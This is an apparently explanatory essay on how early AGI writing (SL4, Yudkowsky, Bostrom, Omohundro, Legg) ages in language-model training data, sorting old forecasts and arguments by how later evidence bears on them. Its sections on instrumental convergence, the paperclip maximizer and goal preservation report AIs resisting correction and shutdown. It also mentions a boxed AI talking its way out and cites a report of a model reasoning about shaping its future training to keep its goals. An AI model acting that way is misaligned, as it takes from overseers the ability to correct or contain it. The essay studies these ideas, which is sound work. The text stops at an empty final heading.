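# How language models should weigh outdated speculation about AI in their training data

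## The early writing on AGI and how a language model comes to read it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting text that people wrote. Some of that text is about AI itself, including writing by a small group of people who argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on mailing lists, in essays and at conferences between about 2000 and 2010. AGI means an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The group wrote before anyone knew how capable AI would be built, because deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on large amounts of data, had not yet succeeded. Here, "early AGI writing" refers to their work from this period.

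A model trained on this material can repeat a forecast from 2001 as if it were current knowledge. It can also dismiss an old argument only because of its age, even though some of the old arguments never depended on how AI would be built.

### Who wrote it, and where

Much of the circle first met on Extropians, a mailing list that opened in 1991 for enthusiasts of future technology. Muehlhauser (2012) writes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that many ideas that came out of the list's discussions were later developed in public by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel.

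Yudkowsky soon opened his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most startling tier of future technology. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to February 6, 2000, and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to July of that year. The institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how to build a safe, or "Friendly", AGI. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member of the lists recalls that AGI was the big topic and that people disagreed about whether it would be safe by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and he eventually convinced the member.

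Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he was collecting chapters for a book with the working title "Real AI" when he asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A first workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, with researchers from Goertzel's social network, which he called "fairly small at that point", and a yearly conference began in 2008. Goertzel said openly that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own AGI projects. He also found that many AI researchers shared the interest but kept quiet for fear of their reputations, so the public record leans toward people who were willing to take that risk.

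The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a wider public. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that the "singularity" would arrive by 2045 (*Technological singularity*, a copy of Wikipedia text on doc.surf). The term roughly means the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval after it. His circle overlapped with the mailing lists. Fox (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, advertised a Singularity Institute event on the SL4 mailing list, with Kurzweil as a headline speaker.

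The discussion began moving to blogs in November 2006. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of LessWrong, a community site that recruited some of its users through SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*.

### Long, confident and close-knit

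These people wrote at length. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a design for a benevolent AI that nobody had begun to build, and runs to about 280 pages, more than 40 of them a glossary. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world, and their collected exchange has about 60 chapters, nearly all written by the two of them.

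Early writing on AGI could also be very confident. When Yudkowsky (2000) posted a document on how to build a self-improving AI, he announced in *SITE*, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." A year earlier, he had imagined such an AI getting hold of a nanotechnology lab through the internet and predicted that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

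Qualifications like that last remark are typical of the early writing on AGI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable. He said outright that 2010 was his guess at the deadline for beating nanotechnological weapons, not the most likely date, but without that explanation it looks like a failed forecast. By 2001 he had added a note at the top calling much of the document obsolete, and he asked anyone reading long after 2000 to "appreciate the historical context". Bostrom (2003) was more guarded still, describing *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. A language model may read a sentence copied from any of these texts without the qualification that accompanied it.

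Most of this material was freely available to people and web crawlers, and enthusiasts made the obscure parts easier to find. According to comments on Muehlhauser's history, the programmer Wei Dai noticed that one site's settings kept search engines away from the Extropians archive, so he made a mirror and offered it to Google for indexing.

These writers relied heavily on one another. Goertzel supplied the first blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as a chapter for Goertzel's book. Of the ten works in Bostrom's 2003 reference list, two are Bostrom's own, two are Yudkowsky's web publications and one is a discussion that Hanson organized. Bostrom mentions "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out, and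 his source is a web page by Yudkowsky. In 2001 Yudkowsky closed a mailing-list reply with ten links, all to his own work. Money and management also connected the same people. Wei Dai wrote in *everything-list and the Singularity* that Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored LessWrong while Yudkowsky effectively owned it.

An outsider who wanted to check the claims could easily end up relying on the same circle of people who made them. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a charity evaluator admitted knowing the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the president of the Singularity Institute.

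None of this makes the writers wrong, and they did not all agree. Hanson opposed Yudkowsky for most of those 60 chapters. Earlier, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) sought criticism of the idea of a singularity by inviting 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Many of the ideas were also older than the circle. Muehlhauser traces the worry that machines might displace humanity back to Samuel Butler in 1863. Still, five of these texts making the same point are much weaker evidence for it than five texts by writers with no connection to each other.

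### The ideas that keep coming back

In 1999, Yudkowsky defined a **seed AI** as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it runs out of hardware or can invent better hardware. In the message *Re*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the labor would go to general intelligence, 10% to self-improvement and 10% to making the result Friendly.

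In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) described to the SL4 mailing list how building an AI would go. Programmers would first code a few concepts by hand, such as "three billiard balls", and get the system to produce one preplanned thought. Then they would delete the concept and see whether the system could form it again without help. At some later point, the AI could learn tic-tac-toe. After that, it would rewrite itself in machine code, and the programmers would become teachers.

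An **intelligence explosion** is a runaway process in which an AI that is better than people at designing AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Yudkowsky's narrower term "hard takeoff" describes an AI that improves itself without significant further human input and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. Bostrom thought going from roughly human level to superintelligence might take "days rather than years".

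The next two ideas concern what such an AI would want. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) stated both in their standard form, slightly after the decade in question but drawing on its arguments. According to the **orthogonality thesis**, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would also have to be good. Because the thesis is only about which minds are possible, it can't be used to predict which goals a given way of building AI will produce.

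**Instrumental convergence** is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants something in the future can help achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. By the same reasoning, it should resist changes to its goals, since with different goals it would stop working toward its present ones. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change a goal to win the trust of others. The physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro had earlier made a similar case about what he called "drives". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would need careful design to keep them from doing harm. The paper appeared in the first AGI conference's proceedings,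 which Goertzel co-edited.

The paperclip thought experiment combines the two. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice toward people. Its programmers made a mistake in its goal system, and it treats everything else as a means to the goal they gave it.

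Other versions gave the AGI other goals. In LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an AGI trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might convert all available matter into computer processors.

### From old text to a model's answer

A developer begins by gathering a **pretraining corpus**, a vast body of web pages, books, code and other text. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In **pretraining**, a neural network goes through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network to lower a penalty, the loss, which for a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … is

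loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the sum over all positions of how surprising the network found the token that really came next.

*The Plan to Singularity* has a sentence that ends "we should plan to develop a seed AI by 2010". If the year is one token, the training penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) for a network that gave "2010" a probability of one half at that point, and 4.6 for a network that gave it one in a hundred. The penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone built a seed AI by 2010 or should have planned to. Training pushes the network toward predicting what this kind of document, by this kind of author, would say next.

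Training indirectly rewards a network for learning facts, because much of the text is accurate and a network that has learned the facts predicts that text better. Training also rewards the network for picking up clues to the author, genre and period, because the same few words continue differently in an SL4 message than in a recent machine-learning paper.

The same process can produce false statements when they fit a familiar pattern. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models generate, has an entry that lists Google, Microsoft and IBM as funders of the Singularity Institute's research in the early 2000s. Research institutes often have backers like these, and readers would expect an encyclopedia entry to name them. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the Singularity Institute's own early appeal for public donations by check, credit card or PayPal, reprinted in Foresight Institute's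 *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

Pretraining produces a **base model**, which continues documents. Given the header of an SL4 message from August 2001, it will probably write more SL4 text, including talk of a hard takeoff. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through **post-training**. They train it on examples of good replies, then have it write its own and reinforce the ones that people, other models or automatic checks score highly. This changes how the model answers and which of its many learned voices it uses, but most of its knowledge of the world still comes from the corpus.

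Developers usually state a **knowledge cutoff**, the date when the training data ends. A model with a 2026 cutoff may also have trained on mailing lists from 2001, and the loss gives the newer text no extra weight.

Suppose someone asks a model how people will build a machine with general intelligence. Yudkowsky's answer on SL4 was that a team would design the parts of a mind, write its first concepts by hand and end up with a program that rewrites itself. An AI researcher in 2026 would describe a large neural network that learns from text and then from feedback on its answers, without anyone writing its concepts by hand. Both answers are in the training data, often undated, and the older one can appear in the present tense. For example, LessWrong editors had to tag the *Seed AI* page for updating because it still described the Singularity Institute as trying to build one. The question alone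 gives the model little basis for choosing between the two answers.

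## Which early claims about AI have been overtaken, and which have not

To choose between an old answer and a new one, a model has to identify which old claims later events have overtaken. A document's age is a poor guide to this, because most early AGI writing makes many claims at once, and only some of them have been overtaken.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough to create a mind. That now looks wrong, since large language models come from a fairly simple training method, a lot of hardware and a lot of text. He also called source code the natural domain of AI, and proposed that AI should first prove useful as an unobtrusive tool for programmers, starting with an intelligent debugger. That seems to have held up well, since by 2026 AI was writing most of the code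 at the leading AI companies. But he expected AI to be good at programming because designers would give it a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as people perceive shapes. Language models instead became good at it because the web is full of code to learn from, and because a computer can check whether a program works.

He also thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and that building one would take a whole industry. By April 2001 he had changed his view. His note on what had become obsolete lists the AI industry among the parts of the plan that might be unnecessary, because a private research team could perhaps do the job with fewer resources. An industry did develop, although he had imagined volunteers sharing open-source code rather than a few companies with enormous budgets. His original prediction was one of his better ones, and a reader who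 skipped everything he had marked as obsolete would see only the worse one that replaced it.

Authors sometimes disown all their early work. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, so readers should be careful about presenting those texts as his current opinion. But an argument doesn't become false because its author has disowned it, so the claims still need to be sorted one at a time. They fall into five kinds.

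| Kind of claim | What has happened since | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The date passed, or the evidence came in, and the claim was false | Someone will probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century (I. J. Good, 1965) |
| Resting on a dropped assumption | People built AI in another way, so the claim no longer applies to anything | Programmers will write an AI's first concepts by hand |
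| Untested | The situation it describes has not come about | AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days |
| Supported since | Later evidence favors it | AI will be useful early on as a programmer's tool |
| Revived | Experts dismissed it, and later evidence made it plausible again | An AI system could help to improve itself |

An old claim is superseded only if it has been refuted or rests on a dropped assumption. The classification is provisional because a claim can move from one category to another. A single sentence often contains several claims that need to be classified separately.

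### How to build a mind

The plans for a seed AI rested on a theory of what a mind is. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described intelligence as a system of many specialized parts that depend on one another. He arranged these parts in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed the past failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He thought a successful project would start from a primitive set of parts that its designers had already fitted together. An outline he posted in 1998 already had a chapter on "domain modules", or "domdules".

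Language models are close to the opposite of this design. A typical one repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times and is pretrained using a single penalty for bad predictions. Nobody assigns one part of the network to concepts and another to deliberation. Developers made these models more capable largely by using more text and computing power, and later by rewarding good answers. Yudkowsky also argued that AI without senses was a bad approach because researchers had tried it and failed. Yet OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from text alone and could write passable essays and simple programs.

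Part of Yudkowsky's theory may still hold. A trained network might well contain many specialized parts that training produced without anyone planning them. In that case, he could be right that intelligence is complicated inside but wrong that people would have to design the complexity. Only the claim about design has practical implications for developers, and it has been superseded.

He described neural networks accurately, but the conclusion he drew has not held up. He called them "generically" intelligent, meaning that people could train them on any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient" for the available computing power. In other words, a network can learn a task if small changes to the network bring small improvements and there is enough computing power to follow those improvements a long way. He intended this as a limitation and added that such networks were not *generally*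 intelligent. As computing power grew enormously, the range of learnable tasks expanded to include much of what people do with language.

Readers still disagree about how much Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted neural networks. His best-known post on the subject is "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (November 2008). In the summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted as *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, the two approaches are just two of many possible designs. Some readers take the post as a prediction that neural networks would fail. His defenders answer that he was attacking one bad argument, that a machine resembling the brain in one respect will therefore share its intelligence. They add that his main objection was about safety, since nobody could see inside a neural network well enough to trust it with great power. Any doubt about what neural networks could do has been refuted. The worry about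 seeing inside them still applies, because researchers can explain only part of what happens in a large model.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (published 2013), Yudkowsky expected a few programmers to combine some deep insights of their own with published work and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. He wasn't imagining deep learning either, as Garfinkel points out, but Hanson's side of the argument fits the following years better.

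People outside the circle around the mailing lists also got the method wrong. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a strong majority of people at a 2009 AGI conference favored "integrative designs", which combine several techniques, over any narrower technical approach. A few years later, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 experts which research approaches might contribute most to AI that could do most human jobs, letting them choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, and the approach that worked was roughly a combination of these three. Logic-based systems got 21.3% and Bayesian nets, which represent knowledge as a web of probabilities, only 2.6%. Almost a third chose "other method(s) currently completely unknown".

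### Who saw deep learning coming

The clearest case within the AGI circle is Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. At the end of 2009, while working among neuroscientists in London, he reviewed his predictions for the year in a post titled *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He guessed that "deep belief networks" (an early form of deep learning) and related methods would become powerful enough within ten years to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He had also noticed that graphics cards could speed up their training about a hundredfold. Nearly three years later, a deep network trained on graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field.

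His reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. He thought that the brain, as neuroscientists were beginning to understand it, was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and that each new finding would narrow the search for a working one. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, draws little on neuroscience. He also wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. AI companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on more computing power. He did expect computing power to keep mattering, because it could help researchers find algorithms and make up for inefficient ones.

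Two years later Legg kept his predicted dates and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. By the end of 2019, learned systems existed for each of these abilities, but no single system combined them all.

Other people also saw the promise of deep learning, and some of them were building it. Legg recommended the papers of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were outside the mailing-list circle and later shared a Turing Award for this work. Like Goertzel, Legg knew researchers who hid their interest in AGI to protect their reputations. In a comment under his post, he added that few AGI researchers spent time arguing on the internet and called the people on the AGI mailing list "a very particular subset of the area". The early text about AGI therefore underrepresents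 some of the researchers closest to the method that worked.

### Forecasts with dates

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of a technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he saw a problem with forecasts like his own: AI enthusiasts had already been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. So he also gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Calendar years are more useful to later readers, who can't interpret "within thirty years" in an undated copy.

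| Forecaster | Written | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | October 2001 | Singularity most likely in 2008–2010, below 5% at 2005 and 2020 | Refuted |
| Yudkowsky | January 2002 | Singularity in 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Refuted |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity by 2045 | Open |
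| Legg | December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI, most likely in 2025, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018–2036 | Open |

In his forecast of October 2001, Yudkowsky assumed that there would be no nuclear war and that the Singularity Institute would exist. Both conditions held, so they don't excuse the forecast's failure. The slightly later range he gave has also failed. In the same exchange, one list member was "still on track for 2006" and another expected to wait about 50 more years, so a model that gives a single date for what early AGI writers expected leaves out a disagreement of nearly half a century.

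Vinge's other claims need to be judged separately from his forecast. He thought that amplifying human intelligence, through networks and better interfaces between people and computers, was very likely much easier than building pure AI. So far AI has advanced much faster. But he also guessed that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". This fairly describes how researchers discovered several abilities of language models.

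Kurzweil's hardware forecast was about right, but his assumption about software has been overtaken. In an interview from the 2000s titled *Kurzweil, Ray*, he estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by the end of the decade and a thousand dollars' worth of computing to reach it by 2020. An IBM supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, and by 2020 graphics cards in that price range could reach the bottom of his range in low-precision arithmetic. Legg was nearly as accurate when he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by about 2020, a mark that the American machine Frontier passed in 2022. Kurzweil also said that developing the software would require people to understand the principles of how human intelligence works, but developers went ahead without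 that understanding.

Some sceptical views of AI have also aged badly. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI as a field, organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 answers, which Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organizers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Aaronson (2008) granted only that superintelligent AI was possible in a hundred years, and thought it less likely than his fellow nerds did. None of these people has been proved wrong, because the dates are still far off, but evidence since then counts against them. A model that corrects for the enthusiasm of early AGI writers by copying the sceptics of the same period would replace one set of old opinions with another.

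Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made from the 1950s onward and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions from experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

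Armstrong had to make judgment calls about phrases such as "within thirty years", and his study included only 15 failed predictions. If people tend to say "about twenty years" whatever the evidence, such a forecast carries little information, but it could still be correct. Legg's most likely date was about 15 years away when he made his forecast and his average about 18, within the range where the suspicious forecasts cluster, but he still looks like one of the best forecasters of the period.

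Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason for pessimism. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes steadily from work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem requiring insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which they suspected wasn't close to being solved because it had been open for so long. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. Their remark about the hypothesis is now out of date, but their argument about insight still holds, since few people in 2012 would have predicted the year or the method.

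### What the surveys recorded

Surveys of experts don't depend on which forecasters happened to publish, but they have other weaknesses, which are easiest to see with the results side by side. The first three rows come from Müller and Bostrom, who also reviewed the earlier surveys. The others come from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace.

| Year of survey | Respondents | What AI would have to do | Median year for a 50% chance |
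|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Reach human level | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 experts in four groups | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
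| 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to 549 people, and 31% replied. The response rate was 65% among participants at two AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had helped to host, 29% among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 10% among members of a Greek professional association. The AGI participants made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Their median estimate was 2040, while the most-cited researchers and the Greek association both gave 2050. The overall median of 2040 was therefore weighted toward the people who were already most committed to AGI.

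By early 2026 the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The report also points out that the median forecast fell by 13 years between two surveys only one year apart. The wording of the question matters a great deal as well. The median was 2047 when researchers asked about machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they asked about the "full automation of labor". Part of this gap is reasonable, since companies take time to adopt machines that already exist, but 69 years is a very long time for them to go without cheaper and better workers. Even small changes of framing within one definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

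Publication dates add to the confusion. Grace and her colleagues surveyed people in 2023, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. A model that sorts sources by publication year would treat the 2047 estimate as expert opinion from late 2025, although respondents gave it before AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues found earlier central estimates, in the 2030s, from prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also found that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

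Experts do better at predicting specific tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey, in which respondents had also predicted when AI would master particular tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, because they had been too confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The magazine's writer found this accuracy astonishing, though the 2022 follow-up survey made him doubt that the respondents deserved so much credit.

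Legg has hardly changed his forecast since 2009. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI agent would handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would include achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His 2009 forecast is closer to current opinion among AI developers than the expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 are.

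### Sudden takeoff

Early writers expected the change to be fast as well as soon. Vinge imagined a runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, thought it at least plausible that economic output could grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week, though the AI would first have to develop advanced nanotechnology.

In the basement story, AI has little effect on the world until a small team with modest computers makes the breakthrough. The first part is refuted, since more than a billion people were using AI by 2026 and no runaway had begun. The evidence on the second part is less one-sided than it seemed a few years ago. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything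 else to the recent growth in capabilities. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, who had stressed insight. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and training still takes far more of it than modest computers can provide. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶.

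The central early claim was that AI would speed up its own improvement. This idea was disreputable for a long time. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) noted that, after half a century of failed attempts, the notion of a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had acquired the label "bootstrap fallacy". In 2026 the idea is taken seriously again. AI does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, and there are signs that progress has accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by the evaluation group METR, used OpenAI's published figures on how well its base models predict unseen code. It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before, whereas previous trends would have suggested a slowdown. People and extra computing power also contributed, so the figure alone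 can't show how much of this is due to AI. The process also differs from the one in the early texts, where a program rewrites its own source code. Today's AI systems write code and run experiments that help to train their successors.

So self-improvement is one of the revived claims, and a takeoff that lasts days remains untested. Most experts never believed in the fastest versions. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median probability of 10% that AI would go from human level to far beyond it within two years, and 75% within thirty.

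The speed of AI development affects whether people have time to react. *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a later essay on LessWrong, predicted that policy-makers and industry leaders would generally know that AGI was coming but would fail to coordinate well enough. The first prediction has held up so far. RAND, for example, now addresses recommendations about AGI to the United States Congress. It is not yet clear whether coordination will fail.

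### Understanding human values and caring about them

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought making an AI benevolent was a matter of giving it the right "cognitive architecture". His 2007 story "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes how such a design could go wrong. Someone asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building, which hurls her out. People care about too many things at once for a short instruction to capture them all.

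Modern language models handle this example easily, interpreting a request to rescue someone's mother to mean that she should survive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should count against the older writing. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested that it would be very hard to specify human values, meaning to produce a usable function that ranks outcomes about as well as a person would. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, could already judge ordinary situations about that well, and it expressed its judgments in plain language that developers could use. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than the institute had expected. He did not claim that its researchers had predicted AI would fail to understand people, or that the whole problem of safe AI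 was solved.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what people want. They said the difficulty was making it want the same things, since a machine can predict human preferences without sharing them. Barnett answered that he was making a different point, which was that developers need a standard of good behavior to train against and now have a workable one that nobody had to write out by hand.

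Each side is right about a different claim. The claim that programmers must define human values in code is outdated, because the models that score answers in post-training work without such a definition. But a scoring model that does well on ordinary cases may do badly when a capable system searches for the highest score, because the search will find the scoring model's mistakes. It is also untested whether a much more capable AI would act on the values it has learned to describe. GPT-4's good manners don't prove the early writers wrong about this, because they are evidence of what the model knows, and the early claim was about what would motivate an AI.

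### Goals that resist change

The early argument for goal preservation in AI was that "almost all systems" will protect their utility functions from modification, according to a summary of Omohundro's paper on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007). A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system wants them. Omohundro allowed for some exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

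Some people found the argument reassuring. According to one version of the seed AI entry on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, a seed AI that starts with a friendly goal and can predict the effects of its actions will remain safe indefinitely, because it would refuse any modification that threatened the goal. The same property is dangerous if the developers get the first goal slightly wrong, because the AI would refuse to let them fix it.

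For years the claim was hard to test because nobody wrote down a utility function for language models, and it isn't clear how far their behavior follows from stable long-term goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety group Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

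This gives Omohundro's claim limited support. "Occasionally" is much weaker than "almost all systems", and a model that tries to protect its developers' intentions is not yet resisting its developers. Unlike in 2007, Omohundro's argument and many retellings of it are now on the web and may be in a model's training data. GLM-5.3 may have arrived at this reasoning because it is useful for almost any goal, as he predicted, or it may have picked up the idea from people who wrote about it. Because the claim may have helped produce the behavior it predicts, it needs stronger evidence than usual.

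### Whether today's models are evidence about AGI

Some people would reject most of these comparisons. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that an AGI would work in qualitatively different ways from anything that came before. On this view, we can learn little about AGI from language models, however impressive they are. Supporters compare them to the hand-written opponents in video games of the early 2000s, which people also called AI and which taught nobody how language models would behave.

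If this is right, many early claims that look refuted or supported are untested. The slow rise of language models would not count against Yudkowsky's views on takeoff, and GLM-5.3 would not count as support for Omohundro's claims. Some people apply the principle only to evidence they dislike, but a fair reader should apply it to all the evidence.

There are good reasons to doubt the strong version. Around 2010, researchers studied small neural networks that could do little more than recognize handwritten digits, yet much of what they learned, including how to train networks, carried over to language models. The idea of a sharp threshold now also looks less plausible. The same essay says that systems short of AGI lack "truly transformative capabilities", but AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and people still disagree about whether to call it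 AGI.

In an old variant of the paperclip story, an AGI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn all available matter into processors. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis without doing so. But the thought experiment was about a superintelligence with no other goal, which nobody has built, so the proof did not test its central claim.

### The newer view gets old too

A model can't simply prefer what experts believed at its knowledge cutoff, because those beliefs also go out of date. In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy published a careful estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The method deliberately relied on general comparisons, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, and on the fact that nobody had built AGI yet. It put the chance at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. A model that learned this estimate as the sober alternative to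 Kurzweil would now give AGI by 2036 a much lower probability than most forecasters do.

When Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasting record in 2022, he observed that many people in the field no longer found arguments for a sudden AI takeoff compelling. He acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions, and he put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. His criticism of the most extreme forecast still looks right. But a model that had reduced his essay to "experts have moved on from takeoff" would have missed the return of self-improvement as a practical question in 2026. A claim that most experts dismissed in 2020 may be a mainstream concern in 2026, and some claims that are mainstream in 2026 will presumably be dismissed later.

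Language models have begun to write some of this newer material. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting for the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, while people directed, checked and revised the text. Future models may well train on the report, in which case their training corpus would contain its median of 2047 alongside Yudkowsky's 2010.

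## How old text enters the training data without its date

A person who finds Yudkowsky's 2010 target for a seed AI on an old web page can usually tell it is old from the design or a date under the title. Developers normally train a language model only on the words of the page, so the model gets neither clue.

### What happens to an essay from 2003

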